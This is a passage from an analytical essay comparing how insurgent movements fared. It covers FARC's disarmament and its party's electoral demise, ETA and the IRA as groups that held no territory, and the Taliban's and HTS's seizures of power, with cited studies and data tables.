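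On the same government's figures, FARC lost half its fighters between 2000 and 2007 but only about a fifth of the territory it controlled. That is roughly what one would expect if it retreated to places where few people lived and the state had little reason to go. Under Cano it returned to ambushes, landmines and snipers. By 2012 it had about 8,000 fighters, or up to 10,000 on some estimates, and no longer threatened any large town. But the army could not find thousands of people scattered over that much country, and coca still paid for their food and ammunition. Santos, by then president, opened formal talks in 2012.

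### What the 2016 agreement gave

The government refused from the start to negotiate the economic system or the future of the armed forces, which settled much of the outcome before anyone discussed details.

| | What FARC had fought for | What it got in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A revolution and a communist society | Ten seats in Congress for two terms, and the right to stand for election |
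| Land | Confiscation of the large estates | A promise to give landless farmers 3 million hectares and to confirm titles to 7 million more |
| Armed forces | Victory over them | FARC disarmed, and the army stayed as it was |
| Past crimes | No recognition of the state's courts | A special tribunal, and no prison for those who admitted their crimes fully |

Voters narrowly rejected a first version of the agreement in a plebiscite in October 2016, and the two sides hurriedly revised it. According to Santos's memoirs, as reported in El País's *Comunes, el partido surgido de las FARC, desaparece en un fracaso electoral* (2026), FARC accepted 58 of the 60 changes its opponents proposed but refused to bar its commanders from politics or to accept harsher punishment for them. Santos was on the other side of the talks, but his account fits the final text, which does far more for the leaders' safety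 and standing than for their programme.

About 13,000 members laid down their arms or otherwise left the war. This total is higher than estimates of FARC's fighters because it includes part-time militia and prisoners. In 2025 the tribunal convicted seven former members of the Secretariat of crimes against humanity over FARC's kidnappings. It sentenced them to eight years of work such as clearing mines and searching for the missing.

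The ten seats were less than 4 per cent of Congress. The agreement also created 16 temporary seats for the districts that had suffered most in the war. ABColombia's *Colombia’s 2026 Congressional Elections and the Road Ahead to the Presidential Race* (2026) lists these separately because they were not for the former guerrillas. The land promises mattered to far more people, but carrying them out depended on later governments, and the next president, Iván Duque, had campaigned against the agreement.

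### The party at the polls

FARC's party won about 85,000 votes across both houses of Congress in the 2018 elections, well under 1 per cent. In 2022 it won about 30,000 for the Senate and 21,000 for the House. It held seats in Congress regardless of these results. The party had made winning votes harder by keeping the initials FARC for its first few years, before renaming itself Comunes.

In March 2026 Comunes had to win seats under the same rules as other parties, and it ran in coalition with another small left-wing party. El Espectador's *Partido Comunes, de ex-FARC, desaparece* (2026) gives the coalition 114,599 Senate votes in a nearly complete count, of which the Comunes candidate, Sandra Ramírez, received 10,474. *CNE ratificó la pérdida de personería jurídica del partido Comunes* (Vela Hoyos, 2026) puts the threshold for staying a legal party at 3 per cent, or 584,362 votes. Comunes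 complained of irregularities at polling stations, but these could hardly explain so wide a gap. El Espectador's *Comunes perdió su personería jurídica por decisión del CNE tras 10 años* (2026) reported that the electoral council withdrew the party's legal status on 7 October 2026.

Fear may have lost the party some candidates and votes. More than 500 former fighters have been killed since the peace, most of them by drug gangs or FARC's own splinter groups, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Mehr als 500 Ex-Guerillakämpfer der Farc seit Friedensschluss 2016 getötet* (2026). But Colombians were willing to vote for the left, and even for a former guerrilla. In 2022 they elected Gustavo Petro, who in his youth had belonged to M-19, a smaller and mostly urban movement that disarmed in 1990. Petro's party refused to put Comunes candidates on its lists, and in 2026 it won about 25 Senate seats, more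 than any other party. M-19 had always been far weaker militarily than FARC, but it was also far less hated, and within a year of disarming it won more than a quarter of the seats in the assembly that wrote a new constitution.

### The factions that kept their guns

Some of FARC's commanders never accepted the agreement, and others returned to war. Iván Márquez, who had led FARC's negotiators, rearmed in 2019 and called his group Segunda Marquetalia, after the valley where FARC began in 1964. The larger faction follows a commander known as Iván Mordisco, and a rival called Calarcá has split from it. Segunda Marquetalia also split in November 2024, when a group that wanted to keep negotiating left. EUAA's *Coordinadora Nacional Ejército Bolivariano (CNEB)*, from the European Union's asylum agency, cites estimates of 2,000 and 3,000 members for that group. An undated American estimate in ODNI's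 *Terrorist Groups* gives about 2,000 fighters for the largest faction alone.

Like FARC before them, the factions live on drugs, illegal mining and extortion, and several have bases in old FARC strongholds inside Venezuela (EUAA's *FARC dissidents*). They spend much of their strength fighting each other. In January 2026 Mordisco's and Calarcá's men fought in the Amazonian province of Guaviare over drug routes and other illegal business, and at least 27 of them died, including four under 18 (Swissinfo's *Cuatro menores mueren en enfrentamiento entre dos disidencias de las FARC*). The Colombian think tank Ideas para la Paz counted 115 clashes between armed groups of all kinds in 2025, up from 86 the year before and the most in ten years (FIP's *El deterioro de la seguridad marca el inicio de 2026* (2026)).

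Their violence against everyone else is serious too. An attack in the south-western province of Cauca in April 2026 killed 20 people, and in October a drone dropped explosives on a river checkpoint there and killed a marine, as El Nuevo Día's *Aumentan tensiones entre grupo disidente de las FARC y ejército colombiano* (2026) reported. Abelardo de la Espriella, the right-wing president who took office in August, refuses to negotiate. By 21 November he had ordered 11 air strikes on various armed groups, according to The Rio Times' *Colombia Says Airstrike Killed 5 Rebels* (2026). The state's forensic institute confirmed that minors died in some of the strikes. His government has also passed a law that offers fighters terms for surrender.

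Mordisco's survival shows that dispersal can still work against all this. He keeps moving along the rivers of the Amazon. Duque's government announced his death in 2022, but he appeared in a video months later. In March 2026 an informant gave the army the coordinates of his camp, and the strike killed six people, apparently including his partner (Semana's *Helicópteros, drones, aviones y bombardeos*), but he was still in command in November.

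It is doubtful that any of this continues FARC's war. Indepaz (2026), a Colombian peace research institute, describes the factions as subregional, with no strategic capacity and no political or military project. RAND predicted in 2010 that parts of FARC would almost certainly become plain drug traffickers, and it was largely right. The factions still govern in a rough way, taxing and punishing people in the districts they dominate. But no one seriously expects them to take Bogotá, and it is not clear that they want to.

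### Power, a draw or defeat

Only a minority of civil wars end in a negotiated settlement, as the war with FARC did in 2016. RAND asks who has won when a government grants insurgents an amnesty and lets their party into politics, which is almost exactly what happened in Colombia. It classes a war's outcome as mixed if the government survives but makes some concessions, and the 2016 settlement fits that rule. The rule rather favors the weaker side because it ignores the size of the concessions, and RAND admits that the line between a mixed outcome and a government victory with concessions is fine.

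FARC lost the war by the standard of its own programme, since the regime it meant to overthrow is still there and so are most of the large estates. The result is nearly the same under the definition of power used here. FARC governed the zone of 1998 to 2002 only until the president changed his mind, though it survived as an organisation able to act for more than half a century, until it chose to disarm. Its leaders did better than the movement. Unlike the Tigers' leaders, who died on a beach, most of the FARC leaders who reached the negotiations are alive and out of prison, and several sat in Congress for eight years.

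The war seems to have been a military draw in 2016, when the army could not finish off FARC and FARC could not win. "Draw" describes the political result much less well, and by October 2026, with FARC's party gone, it hardly applies.

FARC could probably have had better terms around 2000. It then had about twice as many fighters as when it finally settled, it held its own territory, and President Pastrana had staked his reputation on the talks. Its commanders seem to have thought that they were winning and could wait. They also remembered the killings of Patriotic Union members, and with paramilitaries killing people all over the country, Pastrana could not have guaranteed that members of a second party would be any safer. By the time a government could offer them reasonable safety, it was also strong enough that it did not have to offer much else.

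## ETA, 1959–2018: a clandestine group that never held territory

ETA wanted an independent socialist state for the Basques, who live in Spain and France around the western end of the Pyrenees. Its initials stand for "Basque Homeland and Freedom" in Basque. In almost 59 years it never governed even a village. FARC could retreat into the jungle that covers roughly half of Colombia, but ETA's members hid in flats and farmhouses in a small, crowded region that the police could reach by road.

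By the usual count ETA killed 829 people, 486 of them police officers or soldiers and the other 343 civilians.

### Cells, taxes and neighbours

Students founded ETA on 31 July 1959, while Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, was suppressing Basque nationalism. It first killed in 1968, and in December 1973 it assassinated Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, Franco's prime minister and chosen successor. It then split over tactics, and the more violent faction, ETA militar, eventually absorbed much of the other faction.

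ETA had no more than 500 members at any time, according to Sánchez-Cuenca's *Terrorism and territory* (2009). The CIA's *Spain* (1984), a secret assessment that the agency later released, gives the same maximum and adds that some Spanish experts counted only 200 active members by late 1983. ETA militar worked in cells of three to six people who had no contact with other cells, so the police could break up one cell and learn little about the rest. Many of the killers were "legals", young people with no police record who kept up their jobs or studies and killed on orders. After a big attack, the leaders might never use them again. Members whom the police had identified went underground and became planners and supervisors. The CIA doubted that outsiders could infiltrate such a close-knit society, many of whose members spoke Basque.

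Secrecy alone rarely keeps a group going. By one count from the Global Terrorism Database, a large catalogue of attacks, three-quarters of terrorist groups last less than a year. ETA also had sympathisers who replaced the members it lost. Its political front, the party Herri Batasuna, won 14.6 per cent of the vote in the Basque regional election of February 1984. ETA raised money by extorting "revolutionary taxes" from businesses. According to the CIA, it first targeted the rich, in the 1960s, and later demanded large sums from small firms, which increasingly refused. In 1982 the Basque Nationalist Party, a moderate party and the region's largest, told its members to stop paying and promised to defend them.

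### The French refuge

ETA's members crossed into the French Basque Country when the Spanish police were after them. France would not send them back to a dictatorship, and it kept to this policy after Spain became a democracy. The Christian Science Monitor's *French decision to extradite Basque terrorists may draw Spain into European fold* described an unwritten agreement that ETA would avoid trouble on French soil in return. According to the CIA, most of ETA's members lived in the French Basque Country in the early 1980s, and supporting them and their families had become a financial burden.

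The refuge mattered most in ETA's deadliest years, which came after Franco's death in 1975. ETA killed well over 200 people between 1978 and 1980, more than a quarter of its total, including more than 90 in 1980 alone. The CIA reported that ETA hoped to provoke the army into a coup because it expected renewed repression to win back Basques who were losing interest in violence. Some officers attempted a coup in February 1981, but it collapsed within a day. A 1979 statute of autonomy had already given the Basque provinces a parliament, a police force and control over most of their taxes. In polls that the CIA cites, Basque support for ETA halved to 8 per cent between 1981 and late 1982. Some people may have hesitated to answer honestly, but few would have had reason to overstate their dislike of ETA.

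French policy towards ETA changed in 1984. From late 1983 a group calling itself GAL, the Antiterrorist Liberation Groups, had been murdering suspected ETA members in France. Spanish officials were behind it, and a former interior minister later went to prison. Statewatch's *France/Basque Country* reports 71-year sentences for a Civil Guard officer and a former provincial governor over the kidnapping and murder of two Basques. A specialist on GAL, interviewed in Eurozine's *When democracies fight terrorism with terrorism*, says Spain wanted the French sanctuary "cleaned out". After the first murders, ETA's supporters held marches and funeral ceremonies in French towns, and the authorities moved some of the refugees away from the border. In September 1984 France extradited three ETA members to Spain.

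GAL was probably only part of the reason. Socialists governed both France and Spain, and the CIA thought that the French government had come to see terrorism as a danger to Spain's young democracy. GAL's murders also helped ETA's propaganda, which claimed that Spain had not really changed since Franco.

The CIA concluded that the Spanish government might soon break ETA's back. ETA was indeed declining, and it never again killed as many people in a year as it had in 1980, but it went on killing until 2010. It evidently needed few people and little money to plant bombs like the one that killed 21 people at a Barcelona supermarket in 1987. After France stopped tolerating ETA, its leaders still hid there, though they now had to hide from the French police too.

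Police pressure on ETA worked slowly. Caroline Guibet Lafaye, a French researcher who compared databases of ETA's actions and of arrests, found that the heaviest police repression radicalised the Basque movement until at least the 1980s, under both Franco and democracy. Repression became effective only when the courts took part and other countries cooperated. Consistent with this, French police caught ETA's three top leaders together at Bidart, near the border, in March 1992, and after that the police often caught their successors within a few years.

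### An end without independence

In July 1997 ETA kidnapped and murdered Miguel Ángel Blanco, a 29-year-old town councillor, and millions of Spaniards demonstrated in protest. In 2003 Spain's Supreme Court banned Batasuna, the party that had succeeded Herri Batasuna. ETA declared a "permanent" ceasefire in March 2006, after almost three years without a killing, and began talks with the government. In December it bombed a car park at Madrid airport and killed two men, which ended the talks.

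ETA killed about ten more people before it announced the definitive end of its armed campaign on 20 October 2011. In April 2017 it gave France a list of its arms caches. According to the Oman Observer's *Basque group ETA gives France list of arms caches under disarmament vow* (2017), Spain's prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, replied that ETA could expect no favours and no impunity. ETA dissolved in the spring of 2018, when the Basque provinces were still part of Spain and governed under the 1979 statute.

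ETA's violence may have made Madrid more generous in 1979, since the government wanted to isolate the group from other Basques. But Catalonia, where there was far less violence, received a statute of autonomy the same year. The Basque Nationalist Party also gained much more from autonomy than ETA did, because it went on to run the regional government.

### Why groups without territory fight differently

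ETA is a typical case of what political scientists call nonterritorial violence. *Rebels without a Territory* (de la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca, 2012) combines datasets on civil wars with the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 1997, and argues that whether rebels can take land depends mainly on the strength of the state. In its data, territorial insurgencies are most common in poor countries and nonterritorial ones in countries at a middle level of development, while rich countries have almost no internal violence. Nonterritorial violence is also more likely in old states and in democracies. Spain in the late 1970s fits all of these conditions well.

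A group without land has to live among its enemy's police. It cannot wear uniforms, drill large units or store heavy weapons, so it stays small. Sánchez-Cuenca, borrowing from the economist Thomas Schelling, distinguishes brute force from coercion, much as Biddle does. Guerrillas can use both, because they can seize a village and rule it, but a clandestine group can only coerce.

De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca (2015), in *How Armed Groups Fight*, tested whether this shows in the choice of attacks. They took 122 groups from the database that had each killed at least ten people, and recorded whether each one had bases, permanent roadblocks or a population under its rule inside the country it was fighting. ETA's houses in France would not count. They then compared the share of bombings with the share of "facility attacks", in which a team assaults a building or post and usually tries to occupy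 it. Their model gives these percentages for groups with fewer than 1,000 recruits before 1989:

| Type of group | Facility attacks | Bombings | Assassinations | Kidnappings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clandestine | 27 | 45 | 23 | 5 |
| Controls uninhabited land | 45 | 31 | 17 | 7 |
| Controls land and people | 60 | 21 | 11 | 7 |

The contrast is weaker after 1989, when the model predicts that even small clandestine groups will carry out more facility attacks (48 per cent) than bombings (22 per cent). This conflicts with a strict version of the argument, although the database counts bank robberies as facility attacks, and clandestine groups rob banks for money. A refuge in a neighbouring country had a small and statistically insignificant effect on the balance between bombings and facility attacks.

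Causation could also run the other way, with rebels gaining land because they assault police stations instead of planting bombs. De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca reply that groups quickly learn how strong the state is and settle into either holding territory or staying clandestine, so the period in which tactics win land is usually short. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a strong state could prevent rebels from both holding land and assaulting police stations. Their comparison of places is more convincing because it follows the same groups. Rebels who ruled populated land used bombs in 11 per cent of their attacks in most of the country, but in 35 per cent of their attacks in the two largest cities, where they too had to hide.

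ETA's extortion shows that a clandestine group can collect a kind of tax. *Social Control in Civil Wars*, a 2023 article, proposes measuring armed groups' access to people and their resources separately from their control of land, partly because people move. The distinction seems useful. But ETA could not openly force people to pay, so its income was at risk once a popular party told them to refuse.

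Territory seems to matter for success as well. De la Calle, Foley and Sánchez-Cuenca (2011) found that terrorist groups achieve less politically than guerrillas, and that control of territory explains the difference better than the choice of targets does. They were disputing Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), which found that 28 groups achieved only three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7 per cent. Abrahms blamed attacks on civilians, because groups that hit civilian targets more often than military ones consistently failed. His explanation fits ETA poorly, because ETA failed even though 65 per cent of the people it killed were police or soldiers, according to Sánchez-Cuenca's data.

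### The Provisional IRA

The Provisional IRA split from an older Irish Republican Army in 1969 and fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland and unite the island. De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca class it as nonterritorial, like ETA. By Sánchez-Cuenca's figures, it had about 900 members and killed 1,646 people, and it was the only clandestine group in Western Europe since 1965 to kill more than a thousand. About 60 per cent of its victims were police or soldiers, a slightly lower share than ETA's.

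The IRA came closer than ETA to holding ground. In the early 1970s it kept the security forces out of "no-go areas" in Belfast and Derry, until the British army sent in thousands of troops in July 1972 and met very little resistance. In south Armagh, on the border, ambushes and landmines forced the army to move its soldiers by helicopter for years. The IRA punished petty criminals in Catholic districts by shooting them in the knees, and it could retreat into the Republic of Ireland. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks this refuge and the partial control of these districts explain why it killed so many people. Both also helped it attack England. The lorry bomb that exploded in London's Docklands in February 1996, ending the IRA's ceasefire, came from south Armagh.

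The war ended with the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998. Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom, but Irish nationalists and pro-British unionists had to share its government. The British released more than 400 paramilitary prisoners early. Sinn Féin, the IRA's political party, took two ministries in 1999, and Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, became deputy first minister in 2007. By the definition used here, the republican movement won a share of power through its party, but not the united Ireland it had fought for.

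Sinn Féin won 13.4 per cent of Northern Ireland's vote in the 1983 general election, slightly less than ETA's party, Herri Batasuna, won in the Basque Country the following year. But Sinn Féin took more than two-fifths of the Irish nationalist vote, while Herri Batasuna took less than a quarter of the Basque nationalist vote. Madrid could therefore satisfy most Basque nationalists in 1979 without ETA. London tried for two decades to settle with moderate Irish nationalists alone, but the IRA was always strong enough to keep fighting.

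Sinn Féin's leaders, Gerry Adams and McGuinness, also brought most of the IRA with them into the settlement. Batasuna's leaders staked a great deal on the 2006 talks with Madrid, but ETA ended the talks with a bomb. The ban on Batasuna gave the Basque separatist left a strong reason to reject violence, because it could not stand in elections otherwise. It rejected violence before ETA gave up, and its votes rose. In April 2024 the coalition it leads, EH Bildu, won 27 of the 75 seats in the Basque parliament, as many as the Basque Nationalist Party. ETA had probably been holding back support for pro-independence candidates for years.

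The terms each government could offer probably mattered most. Britain had governed Northern Ireland directly for most of the time since 1972, so it could offer republicans seats in a new government, and it was willing to let the territory leave if a majority there voted to. Spain had already given the Basques self-government, and its constitution calls the nation indissoluble, so no Spanish government could easily grant ETA's remaining demand. ETA also had less to bargain with by 2011, when it could offer little beyond disbanding, than the IRA had in 1996, when it could still bomb London and Manchester.

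The IRA's leaders were willing to accept much less than they had fought for, while ETA's leaders became willing only when it was too late to be offered much. Even so, the IRA may not have gained much by fighting so long. In 1973, at Sunningdale, Britain, Ireland and Northern Ireland's moderate parties agreed on a power-sharing government. The IRA opposed it, and a strike by unionist workers brought it down within months. Seamus Mallon, a moderate nationalist who became deputy first minister in 1998, called the Good Friday Agreement "Sunningdale for slow learners".

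## The Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham: survivors that took power

The Taliban, a movement led mostly by Pashtun clerics from southern Afghanistan, lost power in two months in 2001 and took it back in August 2021. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian Islamist group that grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, was confined to one corner of Syria and close to defeat in early 2020, but took Damascus in December 2024. Both formed their country's government, while the IRA's party got only some of the ministries in one province. Of recent cases, these two are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that movements that survive seldom win.

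### From Kandahar to Quetta

When American bombing began on 7 October 2001, the Taliban governed most of Afghanistan. In the north they were fighting along front lines against the Northern Alliance, a coalition of mostly Tajik, Uzbek and Hazara commanders. Taliban infantry sat in trenches, which small teams of American soldiers pointed out to the bombers. The Taliban lost Mazar-i-Sharif, the main northern city, on 9 November, Kabul on 13 November and Kandahar, their home city, in early December. Thousands of their fighters surrendered. Most of the others returned to their villages or crossed into Pakistan, where the leaders settled around the city of Quetta.

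Pakistan's army had backed the Taliban in the 1990s and never fully dropped them, although its government joined the American side after the attacks of September 2001. Schroden (2021), in *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, notes that Russia, Iran and Gulf states also helped the Taliban, but he considers Pakistan's help the most significant. Pakistan gave the leaders shelter and strategic advice, and helped the Taliban recruit, train, deploy and rest their fighters. It also kept some control over the leaders. In 2010 it arrested Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's deputy leader, who had reportedly been in touch with the Afghan government on his own initiative, and held him for eight years.

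The Americans killed some Taliban in Pakistan with drones, including the movement's leader in 2016. They never sent an army after the rest, because Pakistan had nuclear weapons and many of the supplies for American troops in Afghanistan passed through it. The sanctuary was probably essential to the Taliban, but Carter Malkasian, a historian of the war, told a seminar summarised by NSI, a research company, that the Taliban's religious standing and Afghans' grievances against their government also contributed to the movement's return.

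Like Giap in the Red River Delta, the Taliban tried to hold ground too early. In the summer of 2006 they dug in among the vineyards and ditches of Panjwai, west of Kandahar. That September a Canadian-led NATO force drove them out in about two weeks, and NATO claimed to have killed more than 500 of them. The Taliban then relied mainly on roadside bombs, ambushes and assassinations.

President Obama raised the number of American troops to about 100,000 by 2010, and they pushed the Taliban out of much of Helmand and Kandahar provinces. But he had already announced in a speech that the troops would start to leave in mid-2011, so the Taliban could wait in Pakistan until the Americans left. David Petraeus, then the senior American commander for the region, later told investigators that he first heard of the date two days before the speech.

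### The countryside first

The American and NATO combat mission ended in December 2014, leaving behind advisers, aircraft and some special forces. In September 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, in the north, the first provincial capital to fall to them since 2001. They held it for about two weeks before the Afghan army, with American special forces and air support, took it back. In 2019 they entered Kunduz again and, at the same time, Pul-e Khumri, the capital of the neighboring province, but they kept neither. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, noted that they had never before held positions in two provincial capitals at once. The Taliban could not stay in the cities they entered as long as American aircraft could bomb any large group of fighters.

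The Taliban did better in the countryside. FDD's Long War Journal (2021) describes how they set up a shadow government in remote districts, taxed residents, recruited fighters, built training camps and stockpiles, and attacked neighbouring districts from there. The journal's counts, cited by Schroden, show the government controlling 217 of Afghanistan's 407 districts in November 2017 and 129 in April 2021. In early 2021 Schroden judged that areas under Taliban control effectively surrounded 15 of the 34 provincial capitals. The Taliban had also cut many minor roads and parts of Highway 1, which circles the country. Much as Mao had advised, they turned districts they visited into districts they governed, and they also had the backing of a friendly country.

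By then the Afghan army was more scattered than the Taliban, with its men spread across thousands of checkpoints and small bases. American officers had urged it for years to pull back to the cities and main roads, but Afghan leaders mostly refused because they feared that giving up posts would make the government look weak. Masoud Andarabi, a former interior minister, said that ethnic politics often decided the matter, since a Pashtun president could hardly abandon Pashtun areas. The posts had the drawbacks of both strategies, because the Taliban knew where each one was and each was too small and isolated to resist for long.

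Long War Journal made the opposite criticism, arguing that the government had given the Taliban places from which to attack the towns by abandoning rural districts. Both criticisms seem fair, but for different years. The Taliban gained a district's taxes and recruits when the army left early, but if the army stayed after the supplies stopped coming, they took the district anyway, along with the garrison's weapons.

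### The Doha agreement

On 29 February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. Baradar, whom Pakistan had released in 2018, signed for the Taliban. The text is public as the UN Security Council's *Agreement for Bringing Peace to Afghanistan* (2020). The United States promised to withdraw its own and its allies' troops, contractors, trainers and advisers within 14 months. The Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies, and to open talks with other Afghans. The agreement left a ceasefire to be discussed in those talks.

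The Afghan government took no part in the negotiations, but the agreement provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for up to 1,000 people held by the Taliban. The government objected and gave way only under American pressure, including a threat to withhold aid. Most of the freed Taliban reportedly returned to the war, and one led the assault on Lashkar Gah, the capital of Helmand, in July 2021. Afghanistan Analysts Network's *A Quarter of Afghanistan's Districts Fall to the Taleban* argues that the Taliban used the American wish for talks to obtain the withdrawal, the prisoner release and more international standing, while showing little interest in a settlement with Kabul.

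The change in American bombing mattered at least as much. In *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR) counted 7,423 American air strikes in 2019, the most since at least 2009. The United States cut back sharply after the agreement, and the small Afghan air force could not make up the difference. According to SIGAR, this let the Taliban move from hit-and-run attacks to massing large forces against isolated bases. The Viet Minh had made a similar move in 1950 with Chinese weapons and new regular divisions, but the Taliban mainly needed fewer air strikes.

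### Outposts, districts, cities

On 14 April 2021 President Biden announced that all American troops would leave Afghanistan by 11 September. The Taliban attacked across the country from 1 May, the Doha agreement's deadline for the withdrawal.

The Taliban began with the outposts and used the same method many times. They cut the road to a post and waited for food, water and ammunition to run low. Then a member of one of their "Invitation and Guidance Committees" telephoned the commander, or village elders came to see him. The usual offer was that the men could go home alive, sometimes with money for the journey, if they handed over their weapons. The Taliban often kept their word, filmed the handover and used the pictures to persuade others.

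After ten days of talks over seven outposts in Laghman, east of Kabul, at least 120 soldiers and police left under safe passage. The elders mainly argued that no reinforcements were coming, which was largely true. The Taliban also falsely told some soldiers that the Americans had already promised the district to the Taliban. A former Afghan official told SIGAR that unpaid police took the money and left, and that nearby soldiers then ran too, fearing the police had betrayed them.

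The districts followed. Schroden gives these counts from Long War Journal for 2021:

| | Taliban control | Contested | Government control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 77 | 194 | 129 |
| Mid-June | 104 | 201 | 94 |
| Mid-July | 216 | 118 | 73 |

The first two rows leave out seven or eight districts. The big change came after mid-June, when the air force was wearing out. Three-quarters of the American contractors who had maintained most of its aircraft left between April and June. Over the same months, the share of the air force's Black Hawk helicopters fit to fly fell from 77 to 39 per cent, while the number of missions rose. The commandos, Afghanistan's best troops, were rushing from one lost district to another.

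The Taliban put much of their early effort into the north, where resistance to them had been strongest in the 1990s. In *Menace, Negotiation, Attack*, Clark (2021) thinks they wanted to prevent anyone from rebuilding the Northern Alliance. The army's leaders had expected the main attack in the south and sent reinforcements to Helmand. Haibatullah Alizai, who became army chief just before the government fell, told SIGAR that army leaders had thought they could control the north. The Taliban also seized border crossings, which let them tax the trade themselves. Customs had brought the government more than $438 million in the first five months of the year.

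By mid-July the Taliban held just over half of all district centres but no provincial capitals. Clark reports speculation that they were waiting for the last foreign troops to go, or that a secret annex to the Doha agreement protected the cities. Neither explanation is proven, but the delay made military sense either way. American aircraft would most likely have intervened in the cities, where the army also had the most men. Cities cut off by road also weakened without being attacked. In the northern city of Taloqan, shopkeepers sold almost nothing but food, and prices of staples such as cooking oil had jumped in the region's cities.

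The Americans left Bagram, their largest air base, in early July. On 6 August the Taliban captured their first provincial capital, Zaranj, after its garrison fled to Iran. Over the next nine days they took almost all the others. Aybak, in the north, surrendered without a shot, and the governor of Ghazni bargained for safe passage. Herat, Kandahar and Lashkar Gah fell around 13 August after nearly a month of hard fighting. By 15 August, when the Taliban reached Kabul and President Ashraf Ghani fled the country, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved.

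### Idlib

HTS and the Islamic State grew out of the same organization. In 2011 Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, whose men later took Mosul, sent a Syrian member known as Abu Mohammad al-Jolani home to start a branch there. Jolani, whose real name is Ahmed al-Sharaa, called it Jabhat al-Nusra. He broke with Baghdadi in 2013 and stayed with al-Qaeda until 2016. In January 2017 he merged his group with several others to form HTS. By then the group aimed to overthrow President Bashar al-Assad rather than wage a worldwide jihad.

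Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was based in Idlib, a province on the Turkish border where rebels had captured the provincial capital in 2015. As Assad's army retook other parts of Syria, it let many defeated rebels and their families leave by bus for Idlib, and the area's population grew to about three million.

HTS first fought the other rebels there, and by January 2019 it had beaten Ahrar al-Sham, its strongest rival. *From Fragmentation to Victory* (Urlati 2026), a Leiden University master's thesis that draws on interviews with specialists, describes how HTS then funded itself. HTS set up a civilian administration, the Syrian Salvation Government, controlled the Bab al-Hawa crossing into Turkey, taxed goods and traffic, and founded a company with exclusive rights to import fuel. The other large groups depended on money from Turkey and Qatar.

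HTS was still too weak to hold its land. Assad's army attacked with Russian air support, and by the spring of 2020 HTS and its allies had lost 40 per cent of their territory. According to Urlati, many diplomats and experts expected the rest to fall within a few months or, at most, a couple of years.

Turkey prevented that. It already had more than three million Syrian refugees and had stationed soldiers in Idlib to avoid another wave. On 27 February 2020 an air strike killed more than 30 of them, and Turkey answered with drones and artillery that destroyed many of the Syrian army's tanks and guns. On 5 March Presidents Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey and Vladimir Putin of Russia agreed on a ceasefire in Moscow. Turkey kept thousands of troops in the province, and despite continued shelling and air raids, the front line hardly moved for more than four years.

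Turkey officially listed HTS as a terrorist organisation, but it protected the land HTS held and the people living there, which had much the same effect as protecting HTS itself. The Tamil Tigers had hoped for a foreign rescue of this kind, but none came.

### One command

HTS used the ceasefire to bring the rebels in Idlib under one command. In 2019 Ahrar al-Sham and Faylaq al-Sham, another large group, together still had about as many fighters as HTS, with fewer than 10,000 on each side. Jerome Drevon, a specialist whom Urlati interviewed, thinks HTS knew that these groups would refuse a humiliating order to dissolve, and that neither side could survive another offensive alone.

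So they made a bargain in which the other groups gave up governing and concentrated on fighting, while HTS ran the administration. A joint operations room gave each brigade a sector and forbade any group to start an operation without its consent. In 2021 the rebels opened a military college to train all their fighters the same way.

Schwab's *Armed Group Constellations in Multiparty Civil Wars* describes a less voluntary process, in which mergers and joint institutions went together with coercion and the member groups gradually lost their independence. The two accounts fit together fairly well, because the other groups were still strong enough to negotiate, but the rival they negotiated with had just defeated them.

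### Twelve days

On 27 November 2024 the rebels attacked towards Aleppo. Schwab writes that the operation began as a limited response to repeated government bombardment. Aleppo, a city of about two million people, fell within three days. The rebels took Hama on 5 December and reached Homs two days later. Assad flew to Moscow on 8 December, on the twelfth day of the offensive.

Russia, Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah had saved Assad in earlier years, but this time none of them sent enough help to matter. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Iran had spent the year in open conflict with Israel. Hezbollah had once sent Assad thousands of fighters, but Israel had since killed most of its senior leaders. His own army was underpaid and demoralised, and soldiers deserted in large numbers. On 4 December he ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers, but it came far too late.

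Fighters from the southern province of Daraa, who were outside HTS's command, reached Damascus before HTS did. But HTS had by far the strongest organisation among the rebels, and Sharaa became interim president in January 2025.

### What the two had in common

| | Taliban | HTS |
|---|---|---|
| Protected place to organise | Pakistan, and later the rural districts they governed | Idlib, behind the ceasefire line |
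| Outside sponsor or protector | Pakistan, with shelter, advice and help in recruiting and training | Turkey, with troops and the ceasefire |
| Unified command | One leadership since the 1990s | A joint command that HTS dominated from 2020 |
| Opponent's loss of backers | American troops, aircraft and contractors left in 2020 and 2021 | Russia, Iran and Hezbollah could not or would not rescue Assad in 2024 |

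The Taliban's sanctuary was the safer of the two because the Americans were not willing to invade it. HTS had to defend a fixed piece of land, Idlib, and would probably have lost it without Turkey. Idlib was a stronghold that became a sanctuary once Turkey's stronger army protected it. FARC's zone had depended on the government it was fighting, which could withdraw its protection.

The Taliban's unity was unusual. Their founder, Mullah Omar, died in 2013, and his deputies hid his death for two years. The Americans killed his successor in 2016. Each time, the movement chose a new leader and only small groups left. HTS had to defeat rival rebel groups before it had similar unity.

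The fourth row shows how the Taliban and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham differ from the movements that lost. The governments of Iraq, Sri Lanka and Colombia all had foreign support while they wore down the Islamic State, the Tigers and FARC. The Tigers lost even though they had a unified command for most of their history.

The Taliban could also plan more easily, because the Americans had announced when they would withdraw. HTS had no such date and seems to have discovered how weak Assad was only when Aleppo fell.

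### Did they win, or did the governments collapse?

Perhaps each movement just happened to be nearby when a weak government collapsed, in which case its strategy explains little about how it took power. A good deal of evidence supports this view.

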